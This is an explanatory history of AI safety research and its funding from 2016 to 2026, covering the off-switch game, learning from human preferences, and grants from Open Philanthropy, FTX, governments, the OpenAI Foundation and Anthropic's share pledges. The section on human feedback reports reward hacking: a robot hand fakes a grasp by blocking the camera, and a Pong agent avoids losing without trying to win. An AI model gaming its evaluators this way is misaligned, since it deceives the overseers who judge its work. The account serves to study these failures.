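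Researchers kept working on the approach. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a later post on LessWrong, reports that the results are highly sensitive to their assumptions, but suggests that a machine which is only roughly corrigible might still avoid the worst outcomes. A comment on the post points out that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That is a fair defence of most engineering, but a shutdown button exists for the cases in which someone has implemented something wrongly. The off-switch game explains well why a well-built machine would accept correction, but it provides no backup if the machine is built badly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses how a robot can remain unsure of a person's goal when her best action would be the same under two different goals.

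### Teaching a backflip

Meanwhile, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had tried out an answer to the oversight problem on real learning systems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train a system to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate. Earlier researchers had trained systems on human ratings, but only for much simpler tasks. The method has four steps, which run at the same time:

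1. The system tries things out, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls it a tie.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score behaviour in a way that fits the person's choices.
4. The system trains to get higher scores from the predictor, and its new behaviour supplies more clips.

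The predictor turns scores into probabilities much as chess ratings do. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores it gives to two clips, then:

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the network scores the clips at 2 and 1, it predicts about a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. If she chooses the second, training adjusts the network to raise the probability it gives that choice. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. They usually trained three predictors and asked people about the clips on which the three disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

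On eight simulated robot tasks, such as walking or balancing a pole, the system needed only 700 human comparisons to perform nearly as well as ordinary training with the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. The system beat ordinary training at the driving game *Enduro* because people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking a car. It never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because very short clips of that game are confusing.

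In the most famous result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips repeatedly, landing upright, from about 900 comparisons between video clips. The comparisons took less than an hour, during which the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced less elegant flips. This comparison of the two methods is informal, since backflips have no official score and the researchers judged the clips themselves instead of hiring contractors, but the video clearly shows the robot doing a backflip.

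Just as important, supervision had become cheap enough to use on the best learning systems of the time. Most of the contractors' comparisons took three to five seconds each. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

### The hand in front of the camera

The method also produced new examples of reward hacking. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, a system playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it hit the ball back and forth endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explained that the system had reached situations on which the predictor had never received feedback, and that the predictor had overestimated their value. The remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training.

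OpenAI reported another failure that more feedback would not have fixed. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the people watching approved. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

A year earlier, Amodei and colleagues had been hopeful that this kind of cheating could be prevented. They suggested that a cleaning robot would not hide a mess under the rug if it knew that a person would occasionally inspect the room closely enough to find it. That approach depends on a thorough inspection, but in the grasping experiment people saw only the short clip, so a convincing imitation received as much reward as a real grasp. The white lines helped because the researchers already knew what a grasp should look like.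 Supervisors who don't understand a system's work may not know how to expose cheating in this way, and researchers still worry that far more capable systems could game their training.

OpenAI and Google's DeepMind paid for this research. Dewey said that Open Philanthropy had neither funded the collaboration nor played a direct role in it, although the foundation had a separate partnership with OpenAI. He was encouraged that two potential rivals were working together on safety. The companies also had a commercial reason to be interested, since many useful products involve goals that nobody can write down.

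One such goal is a good answer to a question. To apply the method to a language model, researchers replace the video clips with text. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one, a reward predictor learns from their choices, and researchers train the model to write answers that the predictor scores highly. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues published a version for language models in 2019. Researchers used the method to train models to summarise text in 2020 and to follow instructions in 2022. Slides from a robot-learning course (UT Austin, 2023) describe it as an important step in training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

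*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a later talk by a researcher who worked on the off-switch game, recalled that researchers "used to pretend that we'll just write down a reward function". Learning the reward from people removed the need to pretend, but it made the system's behaviour depend on what its judges could see. Someone comparing two chatbot answers can easily tell which is more polite, but if both cite a medical study she hasn't read, she may choose the more convincing one, and the model will learn to be convincing.

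## 2016 to 2022: one dominant foundation, company teams and cryptocurrency donors

In the spring of 2016, Holden Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Four years earlier, he had advised donors against funding the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy, which he now ran, got most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By the end of 2022, it had committed around $300 million to work on these risks.

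### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

The foundation judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. It considered AI important mainly because Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy published the estimate, noting that he was only moderately confident in the 10% but highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He expected AI to do mostly good and doubted that a catastrophic accident was very likely, since people would try to prevent one. But he couldn't think of anything else as likely to change the world so much, so soon, with such a large gap between the best and worst outcomes.

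The cause also looked neglected. Elon Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale. Peter Thiel appears to have stopped giving around 2015, according to Timelines Wiki.

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and he admitted that work on such a distant technology could easily be futile. But by 2016 he knew of technical problems that people could start on immediately. He also thought philanthropists were good at helping new fields grow slowly, and that the growth could be worth funding even if the first research wasn't. This is reasonable, but it makes the decision hard to prove wrong, because a grant that produces no useful research can still count as a success if it attracts a few graduate students to the field.

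### What had changed since 2012

Karnofsky had earlier been sceptical partly because he assumed that the experts who ignored MIRI had good reasons. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled guessing that they, like him, saw advanced AI as a tool.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out, found it very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. He was astonished when it got so much praise. He also noticed that none of the researchers who criticised it used his argument about tools.

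Progress in AI had weakened that argument too. With reinforcement learning, it may be easier to build a system that acts than one that only advises. Karnofsky's tool was also supposed to show its user the reasoning, but deep learning makes it very hard to see how a system reached its answer.

He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise. For a while he worried that he had noticed too late, because the events that convinced him, including Musk's $10 million gift, might have convinced everyone else too. The 2015 grant competition and Daniel Dewey's survey of the field persuaded him there was still plenty to fund.

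Karnofsky was probably right to stop treating silence as a counterargument. But the warm reception of a popular book is weak evidence of whether early research can help. He relied mostly on his technical advisers to judge that. They and the effective altruism community already agreed with him, so he listed an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

He also feared premature regulation. He thought government rules in 2016 would probably slow down useful systems or drive research abroad, and that people with grants to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention to it. He saw few "shovel-ready" projects that the foundation could fund without much staff time. Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff than of money, so in the first year its investment in AI was mostly senior staff's time.

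### MIRI and the Berkeley centre

MIRI was one of the few organizations ready to use funding, but Open Philanthropy found it extremely hard to assess. The foundation asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review recent work that MIRI had picked, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The foundation summarized the work as what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead.

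The four advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, had all just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the main alternative to MIRI's approach. They were not necessarily unfair, since the outside academics were mostly unimpressed too, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. But the echo chamber was a real problem if the foundation had to ask the people behind one research programme to judge another.

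In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. It cited the favourable outside review of logical induction, and explained that it had by then made several other AI grants, so it was less worried that a large sum would look like a strong endorsement.

Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was an easier choice. The foundation gave it a five-year grant of $5,555,550 in August 2016. Open Philanthropy knew of no academic of Russell's seniority who was as focused on the risks it cared about. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety research a normal part of AI and give students somewhere to learn it.

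Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Most of that money was already allocated, and he didn't plan to announce a centre without much more. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who might provide it soon. Its grant was $1.1 million a year, and Russell thought the centre could eventually spend about $7 million a year. The foundation saw only a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

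It renewed its support in 2021 with a grant that now stands at $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. It also paid for a fellowship to bring more people into the field. The amounts in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* add up to about $7.5 million for the classes of 2019 to 2022.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

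In March 2017 the foundation announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit that mostly worked on making AI more capable. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but the foundation instead proposed general support and a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with one other director (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

The foundation thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived early, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on safety. It cared less about providing money than about being close to such a company, encouraging alignment research there and getting to know the leading researchers.

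Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money wasn't meaningful to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, most obviously the foundation's endorsement of it as a safety project. This is a good objection, because OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges at its launch. Another $10 million a year was helpful but hardly decisive, while an endorsement comparable to that of the field's main donor was hard to get elsewhere.

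Open Philanthropy disclosed that the grant also involved close personal ties. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Board discussions are private, so it is hard to tell how much influence the foundation gained. In 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, 100 times what Open Philanthropy was paying it each year.

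### More for policy than for control

In January 2019 the foundation made the largest grant, $55 million over five years, to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy centre at Georgetown University in Washington. The centre's director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that national security officials often care too much about having better technology than their rivals. A country can be far ahead in AI and still have a terrible accident, or start an arms race that makes everyone less safe. The foundation wanted officials to have good advice before they felt pressure to act. It worried that the centre might prompt premature regulation, but trusted Matheny to be careful. Two further grants in 2021 brought its total funding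 for the centre to almost $102 million.

| Recipient | Grants, 2016 to 2022 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown centre | $101.9m | Policy advice on AI and security |
| OpenAI | $30.0m | Building advanced AI, with some safety research |
| Berkeley centre | $17.5m | Technical research on control |
| MIRI | $14.8m | Technical research on control |

Only about a fifth of this $164 million went to the two organisations that worked mainly on the technical side of the control problem. Open Philanthropy also made many smaller technical grants, so the technical share of its AI grants overall was probably higher. Still, its total AI funding was larger than the amount it spent on research into the control problem.

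### Did companies enlarge the field or empty the nonprofits?

AI companies built their first safety teams in the same years. Amodei left Google Brain for OpenAI in 2016, and Olah followed two years later. Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017. DeepMind's early safety team included Jan Leike, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI.

In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei, Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic to build advanced AI and study how to make it safe. Jaan Tallinn, who had supported MIRI for a decade, led its first funding round of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. This made two of the field's biggest donors investors in an AI company, and they could expect most of the money to go towards building AI systems.

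Some people feared that the companies were just taking researchers from nonprofits. The numbers suggest otherwise. Stephen McAleese, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he last updated in January 2025, estimates the size of four company safety teams:

| Company | All employees | Safety team |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1,722 | 5 to 20 |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5 to 20 |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10 to 40 |
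| Conjecture | 21 | 5 to 15 |

That makes 25 to 95 people, compared with the equivalent of about five in industry in 2016. The original nonprofits could not have supplied most of them, because MIRI's research team had three members in 2014 and FHI's AI work was similarly small. MIRI also grew while the companies were hiring: it spent $1.65 million in 2015 and expected to spend about $7.3 million a year in 2020 and 2021.

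The loss was more serious because the field had very few people who could lead a research team, and several of them went to companies. Nonprofits would have struggled to match the pay. McAleese estimates that a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic costs about $600,000 a year in total. At that price, the $4.38 million a year that MIRI expected from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021 would have paid for only seven people. Some of the growth in company teams was people moving between companies, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

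Open Philanthropy didn't regard these moves as a loss. Its advisers thought safety research would probably do best close to the most advanced AI work. One of its arguments for funding MIRI in 2016 was that MIRI generally wouldn't draw people away from the leading labs. The foundation admitted that this was mostly intuition. Researchers need access to advanced systems to test many of their ideas, but an employer that provides this access can also decide what they study and whether they publish it.

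### Cryptocurrency money

Cryptocurrency donors were a second, much less predictable source of money. Cryptocurrency prices soared in 2017, and several people who had become rich from them gave to MIRI. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI combined. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it about $4 million that year, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists him second, after Open Philanthropy.

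Buterin's gift to FLI in 2021 was far larger. He donated Shiba Inu cryptocurrency reportedly worth $665 million, 380 times what the whole field had spent in 2014.

Such a gift can bring in much less than its reported value, because selling a large amount of a coin pushes down its price. If FLI had got half the reported value and spent it evenly over ten years, it would have had about $33 million a year. That would still have made it one of the largest funders in the field, but FLI could not use the money to help researchers until it had the staff and programmes to distribute it.

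The FTX Future Fund gave its money away much faster. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the fund in February 2022. McAleese estimates that it had given AI safety projects about $32 million by August. The grants included:

- $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant;
- $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for alignment theory;
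- $490,000 for a training programme in machine-learning safety;
- $250,000 to AI Impacts for a survey about when AI would outperform people.

Bankman-Fried and his colleagues supplied about $500 million of the $580 million Anthropic raised that April, more than 15 times the fund's AI safety grants.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Its staff had resigned the day before, warning that it probably could not honour many of its grants. Recipients could also lose money they had already received, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before it filed. McAleese therefore left out donations made after the beginning of August, and warned that even $32 million might be too high if the fund never paid some of the grants it had announced.

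Suppose a small nonprofit had been awarded $600,000 in two equal payments and hired two researchers with the first. In November it would have learned that the second payment was not coming. If the first had arrived in September, the nonprofit might also have had to return money it had already spent on salaries. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, announced that it would give back its $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

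Open Philanthropy was the only obvious source of replacement funding for many grantees. It invited some of them to apply, but it also paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much it needed to raise its standards.

### One donor's share

McAleese's overview includes a chart of grants by the main AI safety funders. A comment under an earlier version gives yearly sums that match Open Philanthropy's known grants:

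| Year | Open Philanthropy's AI grants |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2m |
| 2016 | $6.6m |
| 2017 | $43.2m |
| 2018 | $4.3m |
| 2019 | $63.8m |
| 2020 | $19.6m |
| 2021 | $90.8m |
| 2022 | $118.7m |

These figures are commitments, and a few large ones explain most of the jumps. The grant to OpenAI made up 69% of the 2017 figure, and the grant to Georgetown made up 86% of the 2019 figure. Commitments fell sharply in 2018, but OpenAI, the Berkeley centre and MIRI still had about $12.4 million of Open Philanthropy's money to use that year if they spent their earlier grants evenly.

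The overview's chart covers only work on risks from advanced AI. It mostly leaves out smaller funds, academic grants, individual donations and companies' own spending, which McAleese separately estimates at $19 million to $54 million a year. It also excludes the $665 million gift to FLI. He cites two earlier estimates, $40 million for 2019 and $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

His later totals imply that Open Philanthropy had given about $290 million by the end of 2022, less than the $348 million in the table, so the figures for single years are only approximate. Even at the lower figure, Open Philanthropy supplied about 83% of the money from the four main funds. The FTX Future Fund gave $32 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (funded mainly by Tallinn) gave at most $23 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $6 million. Adding the anonymous gift to MIRI and a $25 million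 cryptocurrency donation to FLI lowers Open Philanthropy's share to about 74%.

Some of the remaining money also came from Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. A researcher whom the foundation turned down could apply to that fund, but its grants were typically around $25,000, enough to pay one person for a few months.

Depending on one foundation also meant depending on the judgement of a few people. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave key individuals, including himself, major weight in choosing causes and grants. However, the foundation's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says that its staff often disagree and that it has no institutional view on AI.

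Open Philanthropy was uneasy about providing too much of any organisation's budget. In 2017 it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's. When MIRI (2020) announced a new grant of $7.7 million over two years, Open Philanthropy's share of its budget was about to reach 60%. At least $1.46 million of the grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) had welcomed him as a partner. According to a later update to the post, the foundation abandoned the plan after Delo faced legal charges. It never received any money from him, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid his share.

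## 2023 to 2026: governments, AI companies and fortunes made in AI

Governments first put sizeable sums into work on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for a taskforce on large AI models. That was roughly 70 times what the whole field had spent in 2014, although the taskforce was also supposed to help Britain build such models and use them in public services.

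Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned about the race to build superhuman AI, became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023, and it soon concentrated on safety. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Much of the institute's work is testing companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Governments need this information, but testing a model doesn't make it do what its makers intend. In July 2025 the institute opened a grant competition specifically for alignment research, with about £15 million from the government and several partners, including Anthropic.

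The US National Science Foundation offered up to $20 million in 2023 for research on keeping learning systems safe, with $5 million of that supplied by Open Philanthropy. It announced the first $10.9 million of awards that October. Dietterich had hoped in 2014 that the agency would eventually fund such work.

Companies also tried sharing the cost. Late in 2023, leading AI developers and some philanthropists set up a joint AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A joint fund is one way to address the public-good problem, since no company has to pay for everything. But $10 million was a tiny amount for these companies, and only some of the fund's work concerned keeping AI agents under control. Several grants went to measuring what agents could do in a cyberattack or another large-scale attack.

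### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made a much bigger promise in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment that aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had helped develop training from human preferences. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over the four years.

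The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded, because they fixed the team's amount while OpenAI's total could keep growing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, so the team would get 20. If the company then used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, it would use 4,000 units in four years, and the team's 20 would be 0.5% of the total.

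Even so, a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023 would have been a lot for a field whose nonprofits could afford very little, but the team apparently never got it. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never given it anything close to 20%.

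In a letter to American senators that July, OpenAI described the promise as at least 20% of its computing resources for safety over several years, and wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. This version was more generous in one respect, because it no longer referred only to the computing power of 2023. But the original announcement had been about controlling superintelligence, and safety work across a company can include stopping a chatbot from giving harmful advice, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to keep its customers. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept either version of the promise unless it publishes how it divides its computing power.

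### Coefficient Giving's billion

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, remained the field's largest donor. It has published these totals for its commitments:

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Technical safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | $46m |
| 2025 | $351m | $157m |
| 2026 | over $1bn (expected) | no figure yet |

Outsiders had estimated much less for 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* put the foundation's spending on AI safety that year at about $50 million. The estimates probably differ mainly because people counted different things. The technical figures in the table come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Someone who counted only technical research in 2024 would have found roughly $46 million, because the other $122 million went to security, training programmes and similar work. Estimates based on public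 lists also miss grants that the foundation hasn't published yet, and an estimate of spending will be lower than a total of commitments.

If both columns use the same definitions, technical research grew from 27% of the total in 2024 to 45% in 2025. According to the letter, this happened because the foundation's technical team decided early in 2025 that the field was short of money and people. It no longer lacked useful lines of research, because more capable models had made safety experiments easier. The team invited proposals on a detailed list of subjects and made more than 200 grants that year.

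Alexander Berger, the chief executive, warned in the same letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but in August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It said it was hurrying mainly because its staff had come to expect transformative AI sooner and thought that a lot of new money might soon reach the field, so organisations needed to start growing before it came.

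The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist of the British institute. It was larger than all of the foundation's technical grants from 2025 combined. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep a model from doing harm even if its goals are bad, was to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures the progress of AI, was to get $68 million over three years. The foundation also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

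### Short of staff again

Coefficient Giving now says it is limited mainly by staff time. It said the same in 2016, when its AI grants were about 150 times smaller.

The technical grants of 2025 averaged less than $800,000. At that size, the foundation would need to make more than 1,250 grants to commit $1 billion. If one person can properly investigate 20 grants a year, investigating them all in a year would take more than 60 people. If the average grant were $5 million, it would take ten.

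The foundation now makes larger grants after shorter investigations. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. Tsimerman's $10 million took 12 days from the first conversation. The foundation's 2016 review of MIRI was far too slow a process for granting a billion dollars a year, but it uncovered serious doubts about the research. A faster process will presumably miss some such doubts.

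Hiring more grantmakers is difficult because many of the people who could do the job well could also work on safety at an AI company, where, according to Berger's letter, they might earn millions of dollars a year. The foundation won't match that, though it planned to hire about 70 people across all its causes in 2026 and was considering raising pay.

The foundation also has to choose between giving more to existing organisations and helping to start new ones. A new organisation takes far more staff time for each dollar at first, but it may be able to use much larger sums later. Berger gave the example of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, which began as a side project by students at Stanford. The foundation made its first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and the first official cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its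 former participants work full-time on AI safety and security. A foundation trying only to spend a billion dollars quickly would probably have ignored MATS at the start.

### The foundation that owns a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI's own nonprofit had almost stopped making grants by this time. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the company created its for-profit arm, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that this included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for superalignment research at Berkeley.

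In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised, and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26%. By the end of the year the foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion. On that measure it was the largest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the tax filing, also reports that the foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

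The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it to community organisations. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the following year. By December it had approved grants of that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. It has also promised $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience, with no deadline for spending the money.

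A billion dollars a year is 0.6% of $167 billion. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. Its managers could also reasonably say that shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell.

Only a small part of the money is for the control problem. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, described the programme most likely to pay for it. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs this programme, and at the time it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It covers four subjects:

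- preventing engineered pandemics;
- protecting computer systems;
- the effects of AI on young people;
- the safety of AI models, which includes keeping them under human control.

If the programme split $130 million evenly four ways, model safety would get $32.5 million, or about 3% of the $1 billion for the year, though the actual split may be very different. Zaremba wrote that the early OpenAI team had thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, and that the foundation now considers this only part of what is needed.

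He has a point, since a perfectly obedient AI could still help someone design a virus. But many other donors can pay for health research or community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, including arts organisations and newsrooms. That may be money well spent, but it is more than one and a half times what model safety would get in an even division. In September, however, the foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board. Few people have worked on the control problem for longer, so the foundation's priorities could change.

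### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. People who had started out in a field with a few dozen members now owned some of the largest fortunes in the world, and had promised to give much of their wealth away.

The promises take three forms. The first is a Public Benefit Fund, to which Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* describes the fund as a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half. The fund may give to charities, pay groups of people directly, or deal with the effects of AI on jobs, but it may not use its shares for lobbying or political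 donations.

Employees have also pledged shares to charities of their choice. Anthropic matches these gifts, adding three shares for every share a longer-serving employee gives and one for every share a newer employee gives. About half the staff take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). If a longer-serving employee pledges shares worth $1 million, her charity can expect $4 million. But if the share price halves before she hands them over, the charity gets $2 million, and if she changes her mind it may get nothing.

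The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares in the company. At the listing price, the donated shares would be worth $112 billion, and the founders would keep an average of $4 billion each. The pledge is "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026), so they can delay or drop it without breaking a contract.

The first two days of trading showed how uncertain all these amounts are. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, they closed at $97.17 on the first day, and they fell by 13% on the second. The Public Benefit Fund has about 847 million shares, so its value fell by:

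847 million × $97.17 × 0.13 ≈ $10.7 billion

In one day the fund lost about ten times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year. Nobody had to cancel a grant, because the fund hadn't announced any that depended on the price.

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will then put them in donor-advised funds and may not choose a charity for years. So the field may not receive much of this money for some time.

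No one has set aside a share of it for research on control, either. The first sum that UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* connects with the Public Benefit Fund is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Anthropic's employees are a more likely source of money for control research. UA.News cites a TechCrunch estimate that their pledges and the company's contributions could be worth $76 billion, and interviews suggesting that much of this will go to AI safety and to groups associated with effective altruism. If AI safety got a tenth, it would receive $7.6 billion, several times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. But charities that fight poverty or protect animals are hoping for the same money. In an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the director of a wild animal charity said he had already got to know a couple of Anthropic employees.

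### Cash, shares and promises

Reports on the new fortunes often combine money a charity can spend today with money it may never receive, so the table lists the two separately.

| Source of money | Amount | What exists so far | For control research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | over $1bn | Grants, many lasting several years | A large part, including Resolution |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | $1bn | Approved grants, several hundred million already paid | Part of one programme |
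| OpenAI Foundation, later years | $25bn | A promise with no date | No separate amount |
| OpenAI Foundation's assets | $167bn | Shares and rights to shares | No separate amount |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | about $80bn at $95 a share | Shares | No separate amount |
| Anthropic employees and matching | about $76bn | Pledges, with company shares in reserve | Each employee chooses |
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn at $83 a share | Pledges they can withdraw | Each founder chooses |

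Adding up the column of amounts would count some money twice, because the OpenAI Foundation has to pay its $1 billion and its $25 billion out of its $167 billion. The last two rows may also overlap, since the founders work at Anthropic too.

Figures for spending on AI itself are much easier to find. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to about $740 billion for data centres, equipment and other long-lasting assets is up to about $740 for each dollar that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety.

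Some of the $740 billion will pay for things like warehouses, which makes the ratio too high. The comparison also leaves out other donors, governments and what the companies spend on safety themselves. Adding another $1 billion for these would reduce the ratio to 370 to 1. But grantees will spend much of Coefficient Giving's money after 2026, and not all of it is for the control problem, which makes the true ratio higher.

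OpenAI alone was on track to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it took in, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about $1 billion every eight days.

This doesn't prove that safety research needs hundreds of times more money. A data centre needs expensive buildings and chips, while a theorist needs a salary and some colleagues. But experiments on the most advanced models do need a lot of computing power, and researchers have to compete for chips with companies that are buying them on this scale. Coefficient Giving prefers a comparison with climate change, for which philanthropists gave about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, or nine to fifteen times its $1 billion for AI safety.

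### Money that depends on the companies

The main worry in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) is that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how much those companies are worth. Berger had told the news site Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Those who would benefit include researchers who are supposed to find fault with the two companies.

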